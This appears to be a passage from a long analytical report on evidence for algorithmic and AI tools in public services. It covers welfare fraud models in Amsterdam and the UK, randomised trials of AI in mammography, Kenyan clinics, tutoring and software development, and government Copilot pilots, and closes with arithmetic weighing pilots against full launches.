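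Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes an unusually careful process. The designers chose a type of model that people can inspect and limited it to 15 facts, leaving out gender, nationality and age. They consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. They also tested the caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do.

The model's first version was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. The city changed the weights of cases in the training data until the gap by nationality almost disappeared. Internal tests then suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

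In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and the flagged applications were hardly more likely to deserve investigation. Bias also returned, but in the opposite direction, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. In November the city official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consulting firm.

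Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis based on the city's own data, gives a likely reason for the extra flags. The developers trained the model on past investigations, and investigators had found more than half of those cases worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such a sample will overestimate how often ordinary applicants have problems. Raising the threshold for a flag could have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not have explained why the bias reversed.

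Sources disagree about how the city compared the model with caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city was comparing the pilot with earlier results, and applicants may have changed in the meantime. A lottery that sent half of the applications to caseworkers and half to the model would have shown which did better, with the same 1,600 cases or somewhat more.

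Neither account reports a comparison with randomly chosen applications. Random checks would probably have been easy to beat. A committee representing welfare recipients put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3 percent, while caseworkers' investigations found some problem in nearly half of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a problem can be an honest mistake, but the gap suggests that caseworkers chose far better than chance.

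People who worked on the project disagree about whether the city was right to stop. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, one of its data scientists, points out that the city went back to a process that it had found to be biased in its own tests. Opponents reply that the money could have paid for more personal contact with applicants, and that the city should not have tried to profile poor people at all.

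Whatever one thinks of the decision, the pilot worked well as a test because the city set a standard in advance, tried the model on a limited number of people and acted on a bad result. The city's public record is less impressive. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the entry for Smart Check in the Dutch government's algorithm register, lists the system as out of use. But almost two years after the pilot ended, the entry still included the claim that the model judges applications better than staff do.

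### When half of the flagged people are cheating

Companies that sell fraud software often report what share of the flagged people turned out to be cheating. DutchNews.nl (2018) reported that, of 100 people picked out by one program, half were committing benefit fraud. In Amsterdam, caseworkers without software found a problem in nearly half of their investigations. One of these groups consisted of people already receiving benefits and the other of new applicants, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the company's figure cannot show that its program did better than the staff who had been choosing cases before.

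Other Dutch councils used fraud scores for years with even less evidence. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet that more than a hundred of them used over two decades, sometimes to decide who would get an unannounced home visit. Rotterdam rebuilt its model every year from the latest investigations and summoned the people with the highest scores for interviews. This can repeat the model's mistakes, because the city learns most about the kinds of people it already suspects. Rotterdam stopped using the model in early 2022. According to the Municipality of Rotterdam's *Reexamining benefit recipients*, it then looked into building an improved one and found this was not currently possible.

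### Britain's comparison with random checks

Unlike Rotterdam, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has a random sample to compare its model against. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance on their first payment. Since May 2022, a model has flagged requests that look fraudulent, and a member of staff reviews each one and decides. Staff also review a random sample of requests. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* reports that in 2024–25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as the random sample.

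The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* repeats this figure as the department's own finding, so it does not come from an independent test. Still, it is better evidence than most welfare agencies have. It shows that the model has some predictive value and that the department keeps checking it.

DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid, or at most 7.5 percent of the money. If random checks find problems at about that top rate, the model, which finds them about three times as often, would find them in about 22 percent of the requests it flags. More than three quarters of the flagged claimants would then have done nothing wrong.

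People ask for a Universal Credit advance when they are short of money, so a delay matters. DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) reports a median extra delay of one day for flagged requests that staff later approve. Claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals were more likely to be referred than others.

The savings are modest too. In December 2025 DWP told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. This is less than £1.7 million a year, or under 3 percent of the department's highest estimate of annual fraud and error on advances. The department had earlier said the model contributed to a fall of more than half in this kind of fraud. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* points out that only a small part of the fall came from the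 model. Other controls seem to have caused most of it, although the model may also have deterred some people from making fraudulent requests, which a count of rejected requests would not include.

Beating random selection is also a weak test, and the department's figures don't show whether experienced staff or a short list of warning signs would have found as much. The question is becoming more pressing because DWP has four more models in development and testing, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025).

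### Homelessness and inspections

Los Angeles County uses a model to search health and social-service records for people likely to lose their homes. Staff contact them and offer money for rent or debts, along with a caseworker. Most participants have kept their housing, but many would have done so anyway. Researchers at the University of California have set up a randomised trial to find out how many.

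Moon and Guha (2026) show mathematically in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* that ranking people by risk can also widen the gap between groups when help is scarce. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 300 people in the top risk category from the first and 30 from the second. With 1,165 places, an agency can help everyone in the top category and half of everyone else, so 65 percent of the first group and about 52 percent of the second get help. With 330 places, the figures are 30 percent and 3 percent. People in the first group go from being about 1.3 times as likely to get help to 10 times as likely, although the scores have not changed. A policy of helping the neediest may require this, but an agency that cuts its budget should still expect people near the bottom of the list to see the system as less fair than before.

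For inspections, the simulated gains are large and the realised ones much smaller. In Boston, the economist Edward Glaeser and colleagues helped run a competition to predict which restaurants would break hygiene rules, and the winning algorithms predicted the results of later inspections reasonably well. Hyunjin Kim, Glaeser and colleagues later evaluated a pilot in which a city inspections department received rankings from a simple algorithm and a more sophisticated one. Inspectors would have found more violations by following either ranking than through their usual choices. But they often overrode the rankings, partly to serve other aims, and their decisions did not improve.

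The simple algorithm also improved predictions substantially, so the department could have learned most of what it needed from that alone. But it had not decided how much freedom inspectors should keep. Some of their reasons for overriding a ranking may have been good. For example, an inspector who visits three restaurants on one street saves travelling time, which an algorithm that only predicts violations does not account for.

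The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration chose some of its inspections by lottery from a list of workplaces with high injury rates. Matthew Johnson, David Levine and Michael Toffel found that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9 percent. This gain was realised, but it came from the inspections and not from a prediction. The researchers then used the same data to simulate better targeting, and estimated that it could have prevented about twice as many injuries. This estimate is more believable than most simulations because the lottery showed what inspections do at different kinds of workplace. But it assumes that inspectors would go where the model sent them, and Kim and colleagues found that inspectors often do not.

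### Where the gains came from

The clearest gains in people's lives came at Georgia State, in Kentucky and from the workplace inspections. In each case, selection led to a definite action: an adviser got in touch, attendance became compulsory or an inspector arrived. Little changed where staff received only a prediction and could ignore it, as in the Swiss job centres and the restaurant pilot. Wisconsin's red marks fall between the two, since schools decided how to respond.

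Linking a prediction to a definite action isn't enough by itself. Smart Check's predictions led to investigations, but it still failed because the model was no better than caseworkers at selecting cases. The pattern also rests on a handful of examples, and none of the three successes tested the prediction separately from the help or inspection that came with it. Kentucky came closest, but the people with the highest scores there did not clearly gain the most.

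## What do trials in clinics, classrooms and government offices show?

The tools in the last few sections mostly give an official a score. AI assistants do more open-ended work, such as summarising files, drafting letters, suggesting diagnoses or answering pupils' questions, and the people using them decide how much of the output to keep. Researchers usually measure their benefit with an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system.

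In *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024), Google gave 96 of its software engineers a complex programming task and randomly chose which of them could use three AI features. The engineers with AI took about 21 percent less time, although the confidence interval was wide. Paradis and colleagues warned that the result, which came from Google's in-house tools in summer 2024, might not hold for other tools or later years.

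### Users misjudge their own gains

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got the opposite result a year later. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, although the programmers had expected it to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had saved them 20 percent.

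On a task that would take 60 minutes without AI, the programmers took about 71 minutes with it but thought they had taken 48. An employer who relied on their estimates would have reported a 12-minute saving when the work had actually taken 11 minutes longer.

The confidence interval for the slowdown was 2 to 39 percent, so its size is uncertain, but the programmers' own estimate falls well outside that range. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, including the size of the projects and their strict quality standards. The tools date from early 2025 and are far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. The programmers' misjudgement is more relevant here, because most evaluations of office assistants rely on users' estimates of how much time they saved.

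### When nobody wants to be in the control group

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Programmers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

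METR doesn't trust the newer figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who did join said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment to avoid doing them without AI. One described holding back work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to two hours but makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 40 percent of the programmer's time. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the trial covers seven tasks that would take 70 hours by hand, and AI saves 16 of those hours, or 23 percent. The trial understates the saving, even with fair random assignment, because it leaves out most of the tasks where AI helps.

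One programmer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some programmers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may explain some of the refusals. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it estimated, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger.

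METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments and a return to fixed tasks. It could also randomise programmers instead of tasks, so that nobody gains by withholding a task. But then people who dislike working without AI would have even more reason not to take part.

A public agency decides which software its staff have and which files they work on, which makes a trial easier to run, but it can't easily stop the control group from using a free chatbot. Suppose an assistant raises the share of correct decisions from 70 to 80 percent, and 40 percent of the control group quietly use something just as good. The control group will get 74 percent right, and the trial will show a gain of 6 points instead of 10. If the agency is deciding whether to pay for licences, 6 may be the relevant number, because its staff would keep using the free chatbot without them. If it wants to know how AI affects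 its decisions, 6 is too low. The evaluator needs to record AI use in both groups to know which effect the trial measured.

### When the tool changes before the results appear

The UK's Department for Business and Trade tested Redbox, an AI assistant it had developed internally, from December 2024 to March 2025. The department's evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), came out on 28 September 2026. By then, according to Dennen and Chernbumroong's *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (2026), the government team that wrote the original Redbox had retired its code, and the department had renamed its own, much-altered version. The government had also replaced the department itself in July.

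A trial's results can stay useful for longer if evaluators save each case, the system's advice and what the worker did. When a new model arrives, they can run it on the same cases and see how often its advice differs. The old result is still a reasonable guide if the advice seldom differs, but the agency needs a new comparison if it often does. That comparison is easiest when the agency has always handled a small share of cases, perhaps a tenth, without the tool.

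### Screening for breast cancer

Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis model widely when the outside test described earlier found that it missed 67 percent of cases. In a group of 100 patients, 7 of them with sepsis, the model would have raised 18 alerts, about 16 of them false. It would have caught about 2 of the patients with sepsis and missed 5.

A Swedish trial tested AI in breast screening much more thoroughly. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, software decided whether each scan needed one reader or two, and helped the readers spot suspicious areas.

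| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent and raised the number of cancers found by 29 percent, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

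Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the closest the trial comes to measuring harm, since screening either missed them or they grew quickly afterwards. Their rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35 percent fall to an 18 percent rise. The news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The researchers had designed the trial only to test whether AI raised this rate by more than 20 percent. It did not, though the upper end of the range came close to that limit.

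The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, and that about 82 and 93, respectively, appeared between screenings. AI therefore found roughly 80 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the other extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening would have caught, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused any trouble, and treating them harms the women. Screening with AI caught a larger share of invasive cancers, which have spread into surrounding tissue, and 75 invasive cancers appeared between screenings compared with 89 without AI. Both findings give the first explanation some support, although chance could account for the gap between 75 and 89. Settling the question would take longer follow-up and, ideally, a count of deaths.

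The saving in radiologists' time is better established. A clinic benefits if it can read scans with 44 percent less work, clear healthy women just as reliably and miss no more cancers, whatever the effect on deaths turns out to be.

### Fewer errors and better health in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who train for three years and often have no doctor to consult. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the officer's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), a team from Penda, OpenAI and the county government, compared 39,849 visits with and without it. The development news site Devex reports that visits with the tool had 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

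Many patients recover after the wrong prescription and some get worse after the right one, so fewer errors do not necessarily mean better health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore followed patients for 14 days in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first trials anywhere to test whether generative AI improves patients' health.

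In a trial that assigned clinical officers by lottery, 52 received the tool and 51 did not. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave higher ratings to the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans of officers who had the tool. But treatment failed in 2.2 percent of the patients seen with the tool and 2.0 percent of those seen without it.

Those raw percentages slightly favour the control group, while the adjusted estimate favours the tool, with 23 percent lower odds of failure (from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher). The groups were spread very unevenly between clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients seen with the tool and 401 without, while another supplied 90 with it and 585 without. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the tool's effect with differences between clinics. Adjusting for this is standard, but an estimate that changes direction after adjustment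 deserves some caution.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Only about 20 patients per 1,000 had failures to begin with, so 5 fewer would be a reduction of about a quarter, and the trial does not rule out a gain that patients would care about. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest change in deaths and hospital admissions.

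The better paperwork didn't visibly change treatment for the conditions the researchers checked, such as fever, high blood pressure and malnutrition. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate. Officers followed about 20 percent of the warnings fully, 57 percent partly and 23 percent not at all. In 72 percent of cases, the experts thought the officer's response was unjustified.

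A software error briefly gave control officers in the trial access to the tool, and officers in the same clinic could share ideas. Both would make the tool look less useful than it was. The model, GPT-4o, was more than a year old when the results appeared, and the researchers advise readers to treat the results as a benchmark for their time.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day. She may well be right, and the trial could easily have missed such a benefit, since a child sent home with an undetected heart defect might seem fine 14 days later. But nobody can collect the matching stories of patients harmed by a wrong or ignored alert, because those patients seldom find out.

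### Tutors that pupils do not open

Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported very different results in 2026.

| Place | How students used the tutor | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers led sessions for eight weeks | +0.26 in maths |
| Tennessee | Pupils could consult it during daily remedial maths sessions | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in maths |
| A US university | Students in some sections of a course had access | −0.37 in final grades |

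An average student would move from the 50th percentile to about the 60th in Sierra Leone, the 53rd in Tennessee and the 36th at the university.

The Sierra Leone figure comes from "Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone" (June 2026), in which Google DeepMind reported on Google's own tutor. The gain exceeds what pupils there typically make in a year. Stronger pupils gained most, so the tutor might widen the gap in a school that wants to help pupils who have fallen behind.

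*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with an AI tutor called Khanmigo that coaches without giving answers. Their gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, which suggests that the tutor added little. The researchers found that "engagement was thin", according to LA School Report. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tool is ready for a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". LA School Report also describes a separate Stanford study of another AI tutoring programme. Schools expected pupils to use it for an hour a week, but they averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

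Khan Academy's founder focuses on a higher estimate from the same trial in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. He cites an effect of 0.14 standard deviations for a full year of active participation. That's a fair guide to what the software can do for pupils who use it, but a school that buys it gets the average effect over all its pupils, including those who don't use it. In this trial, that average was about half as large.

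Supervision probably explains part of the difference from Sierra Leone, where a teacher ran the sessions, though the trials also differed in pupils, schools and length. An experiment in 83 government boarding schools in India supports this. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal) reports large gains from helping schools to run Khan Academy sessions properly. Some of the gain in Sierra Leone may therefore have come from the teachers and the practice rather than the AI.

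The most worrying result comes from a university trial, "The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring" (October 2026), which covered 30 instructors and compared sections of the same course. Grades were lower in the sections with the AI tutor. This fits the common fear that students let a tutor do the work they would have learned from, although lower grades alone can't confirm that explanation. A review that looked only for inaccurate answers or leaks of student data would probably have missed the problem.

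### How government offices measured time saved

From October to December 2024, the UK's Department for Business and Trade piloted 1,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for its office software. For one week, users kept a diary of how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. Any estimate of time saved therefore depended on the users' own guesses, and METR's programmers got that kind of guess wrong. Only 32 percent of users returned a usable diary, and 82 percent of those had volunteered for the pilot.

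In *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), the department's analysts sensibly counted time as lost if a user had thrown Copilot's output away or had done a task only because Copilot was available. This cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of 0.5 hours. Counting all new tasks as losses is harsh, since some may have been worth doing, but it is better than counting them as savings.

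The department also watched 11 people work, six with Copilot and five without. Another analyst scored the results from 1 to 5 without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
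| Making slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |

In the diaries, data analysis was one of the tasks where Copilot saved time, but the eleven people the department observed were slower and less accurate at it with Copilot. That is too few people to settle the question, and one weak Excel user could account for the difference. The Central Bank of Ireland ran a more careful, pre-registered experiment, *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025). Staff with AI gave answers that were 17 percent better on a document task and finished it 34 percent faster, but the evidence across the document and data tasks was mixed.

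The British department gave about 300 of its licences to randomly chosen staff, to make the pilot more representative. It could easily have learned more by comparing their work with that of similar staff who were not chosen, using a measure that did not depend on staff's opinions. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity, though it said this had not been a key aim. Some users spent the time on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

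Other departments used larger samples but similar measurements. The Government Digital Service's cross-government study found an average saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own reports and with no comparison group. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a comparison group of 2,535 staff without licences and estimated a saving of 19 minutes. The comparison group was an improvement, but staff got licences by volunteering or being nominated by colleagues, nobody measured their work beforehand, and the outcomes were still self-reported. The department gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025, so a repeat of the study would struggle to find people without AI.

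### Which results carry over to consequential decisions?

The office trials apply least to consequential decisions. The Department for Work and Pensions left its jobcentre staff out of its trial, so nobody in it was advising claimants in person. If caseworkers did save 19 minutes a day, an office of 100 would gain the equivalent of about four extra workers. That could do a lot of good where visits or appointments are scarce, but only if managers used the time for them, and none of these evaluations measured whether saved time was used this way.

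A quick summary of a case file can be accurate in nearly every line and still leave out an old injury that should have changed the decision. To test for this, an evaluator could have some caseworkers decide from the summary and others from the full file, then compare their decisions and track what happens to the families.

The mammography trial is strong evidence about mammography but a poor guide to courts or child protection. Most dangerous cancers are eventually diagnosed even if screening misses them, so researchers can count the missed cancers in both groups. Doctors also know what to do next when they find one. A bail court never learns what a detained person would have done if released, and people disagree about what should follow from a high risk score.

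Penda's trial comes closest to a caseworker's job, because a busy worker with limited training sees one person at a time and is free to ignore the tool's advice. Its results were similar to those from Dane County, where a tool changed some of what officials did but had no clear effect on outcomes. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4o did. But experts approved of 92 percent of the serious warnings they reviewed, so unless the model missed many real problems, most of the room for improvement was in how the clinical officers responded to the warnings.

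## How should unproven benefit weigh against the risk of harm?

Few tools have had a trial as informative as the ones in Colorado and Dane County, but officials still have to decide about the others. The outcome depends on the burden of proof, meaning who must supply evidence and what happens if nobody does. An untested tool stays in use if opponents have to show that it does harm, and stays out if the agency has to show that it helps. In most places, opponents carry the burden today. The American rule of 2024 that benefits should "meaningfully outweigh" risks shifted a little of that burden, but the budget office worded the rule as advice and replaced it a year later.

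### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues, who found seven flaws in predictive tools, want to reverse the burden of proof. The February 2023 draft of their paper calls such tools "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that anyone who wants to use one must first answer each objection to it. They argue that agencies win public acceptance by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so an agency that doesn't deliver these exceeds the power the public entrusted to it. Since all eight tools they examined had the same flaws, they expect new tools to have them too. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they say more mildly that the approach fails "on its own terms", but according to the project's website they still consider these tools illegitimate by default.

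Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that drops its minimum driving age and licenses any teenager who passes a driving test and whom a model rates as safe. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 percent more licences. Accidents fall at first. Then families move to richer neighbourhoods to improve their scores, and teenagers who pass come to think of themselves as safe drivers and take more risks. Those who fail cannot find out why. Wang and colleagues think people would reject this scheme at once, and that they accept similar ones only because they are used to them. The story suggests useful things to check, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence that the gain would fade. A trial in some of the state's towns would show whether it lasted.

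They do not apply the presumption equally in every case. A travel agency that predicts who is about to book a holiday needs little justification. A tool needs more when a government makes the decision, when people cannot go elsewhere, when the consequences are severe, and when it is used to impose a burden such as detention instead of granting an opportunity such as a university place.

Wang and colleagues ask developers to justify why their tools are not harmful, a weaker requirement than showing that the tools help. A score that every caseworker ignores would meet it. Wang and colleagues' objection that good predictions can lead to poor decisions comes closer to a test of benefit, because a developer can't answer it without evidence of the decisions' effects.

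The other difficulty is that the best evidence of benefit comes from using a tool. Before November 2020, nobody could have shown that the Colorado score would reduce hospital visits. Any competent vendor could meet a rule that accepts a well-written argument, while a rule that accepts only a trial would need an exception to let the trial happen. Wang and colleagues leave some room for such an exception, saying that a system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would either leave its shortcomings in place or cause other serious harms.

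A better reason for shifting the burden is that agencies and developers control the evidence. They have the records, decide which cases get the tool and can keep the model secret, while campaigners can do none of this. If a tool stays in use as long as nothing is proven, the agencies and developers who could test it gain nothing by doing so. The argument is now spreading to newer systems, and *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a November paper on risk prediction with language models, cites it.

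### Current practice is unproven too

No agency required its judges, hotline workers or checklists to prove their benefit in a trial. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, call human judgment "such a low bar" that algorithms usually clear it easily. Judges in New York City, for example, jailed about 10 percent of the defendants who posed almost no risk. If a better ranking would have let these people go home, waiting for proof also does harm, because it keeps people like them in jail.

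Ludwig and colleagues estimate the value of a bail algorithm in New York, using the ratio of public benefit to government cost described earlier. The city has about 20,000 relevant hearings a year, and they assume that half end in detention. Kleinberg and colleagues forecast about 40 percent fewer detentions with no more crime, but Ludwig and colleagues count only a quarter of that reduction, or 1,000 detentions, because judges would not always follow the algorithm. They value each avoided detention at 115 days in jail at $1,500 a day, then count only a fifth of that because much of a jail's spending is fixed, which leaves about $34,500. The savings come to $34.5 million a year and the tool costs about $4 million, so there is no net cost to the government and the ratio is treated as infinite.

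The tool would cover its cost even if judges ignored nearly all of its advice, because it would need to prevent only about 116 detentions, little more than 1 percent of the total. The result depends more on other assumptions. The claim that crime would not rise comes from a replay of old records. The city also saves money only if it spends less on the jail, and the researchers report that staffing at Rikers Island hardly changed while the number of prisoners fell sharply.

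Some of the benefit that the calculation attributes to the prediction may also come from the advice to release more people. On the same recent data, the city's old tool would have recommended release for 32 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants, while the new one recommends it for about 84 percent of both groups. Simply telling judges to release more people might have had a similar effect, as Albright's work on Kentucky suggests. New York has used the new tool, which Ludwig's research centre helped to build, since 2019. In early 2024 it was in every courtroom in the city, and the formal evaluation was not finished.

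Their strongest example is a randomised experiment in seven colleges, which compared an algorithm with the usual test for deciding which new students need remedial classes. The algorithm raised the share of students placed in college-level English by 13.6 percentage points and in college-level maths by 2.6 points, and pass rates did not fall. Students earned about half a credit more on average. In this case the existing practice was worse than the algorithm, but the gain can be smaller when the alternative is a good simple rule. Ludwig and colleagues cite a study in which an algorithm for predicting police misconduct did only modestly better than a count of each officer's past incidents.

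The researchers chose their examples, and they say it would be premature to claim that algorithms are better value than other policies on average. They want more pilots and trials, and say they are not arguing that governments should start rolling these tools out. To justify immediate use, an official would also have to argue that the tool will probably help in their particular agency, and that the benefit lost by waiting is greater than the harm a useless tool would do.

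### Using a tool a little to find out

Limited use that produces evidence is an alternative to both a ban and a full launch. An example shows when limited use is worth the delay. Suppose a tool has a 40 percent chance of working. It would prevent 50 harms a year if it works and none if it doesn't. Either way, it would cause 25 harms a year, such as investigations of blameless families. Suppose also that prevented and caused harms count equally.

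If the agency uses the tool in every case, the average result each year is

0.4 × 50 − 25 = −5

A one-year pilot in a tenth of cases has an expected loss of 0.5, a tenth of the expected loss from using the tool in every case. Suppose the pilot settles whether the tool works. The agency then adopts a working tool, for a net gain of 25 a year, or drops a useless one. If the tool has a 40 percent chance of working, the expected gain for each later year is 0.4 × 25 = 10. The result would be different for a tool with an 80 percent chance of working.

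| Average harms prevented, minus harms caused | 40% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Never use the tool | 0 | 0 |
| Use it in every case, each year | −5 | +15 |
| Pilot in a tenth of cases, first year | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Each year after the pilot | +10 | +20 |

If the tool has a 40 percent chance of working, the pilot beats both a ban and an immediate launch. At 80 percent, the pilot yields 13.5 less than an immediate launch in the first year but 5 more in each later year, because the agency avoids the one-in-five chance of keeping a useless tool. The pilot has the higher total only after three further years, at 61.5 against 60. An agency that expects to replace the tool after two years would do better to launch it at once.

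An agency with a promising tool can also reverse the pilot, giving the tool to nine tenths of cases and withholding it from a random tenth. The two groups are the same sizes as before, so the comparison is about as precise. The first year now yields 13.5, and by the end of the second year the plan is ahead of a full launch, with a total of 33.5 against 30. Officials who are confident in a tool therefore lose very little by keeping a comparison group.

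Wang and colleagues suggest allocating scarce places by lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, because nobody can predict well who will succeed. The lottery would also show how getting a place affects people, though the researchers doubt it would suit decisions such as bail.

Without a pilot, a full launch is better than a ban only if the chance that the tool works exceeds the harms it causes divided by the harms it prevents when it works. In the example, that is 25 ÷ 50, or 50 percent. If the tool caused 45 harms, the chance would have to exceed 90 percent. If it caused 2, as an offer of free tutoring might, the chance would only have to exceed 4 percent. This supports Wang and colleagues' view that the bar should rise with the severity of the consequences. It also means that a school may be reasonable to act on a shaky prediction when a court would not be.

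### What changes the sums

The example assumes that a one-year pilot settles the question, which is optimistic for a small agency or a rare outcome. If the pilot took three years, the agency would give up 1.5 at the 40 percent chance, which hardly matters. At the 80 percent chance, it would give up 40.5 and need nine more years to catch up. A trial that could never settle the question would bring only losses.

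It also assumes that the agency drops a tool that fails, as Amsterdam did. If officials are as likely to keep a failed tool as to drop it, because they have already paid for it and trained their staff, the average gain after the pilot falls from 10 a year to 2.5 at the 40 percent chance of success.

Some harm cannot be undone. If such harm grows with use, as wrongful removals of children do, starting with a pilot is safer, because a full launch would do ten times as much damage before anyone knew whether the tool worked. A pilot gives much less protection when the harm comes all at once. Suppose the agency must first link everyone's health records, and this causes 10 harms through leaks, however few cases the pilot covers. At the 40 percent chance, the pilot then loses 10.5 in its first year and needs two further years to make up for it. With 200 such harms it would need 21 years, so the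 agency should find another way to test the tool or not use it.

Waiting can also lead to irreversible harm, since a child may die while an agency runs a pilot. The example already counts that death among the 50 harms the tool might have prevented. Adding an extra margin of caution only for the harms a tool causes would implicitly give them more weight than the harms it would have prevented.

### How likely is a tool to work?

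The answer depends heavily on the chance of success, which history suggests is often low in criminal justice. Megan Stevenson, who studied the Kentucky and Virginia risk scores, argued in 2023 that most of the limited criminal justice reforms tested in randomised trials had little lasting effect. The trials in Dane County and Shreveport fit this pattern. If only one tool in ten works, a full launch in the example causes, on average, 20 more harms a year than it prevents. The pilot causes a net 2 harms on average, and then prevents an average of 2.5 a year, so even a modest fixed cost for running the trial could make it a bad use of money. An agency with ten such tools to choose from should pilot the most promising one or two, or spend the money on something else.

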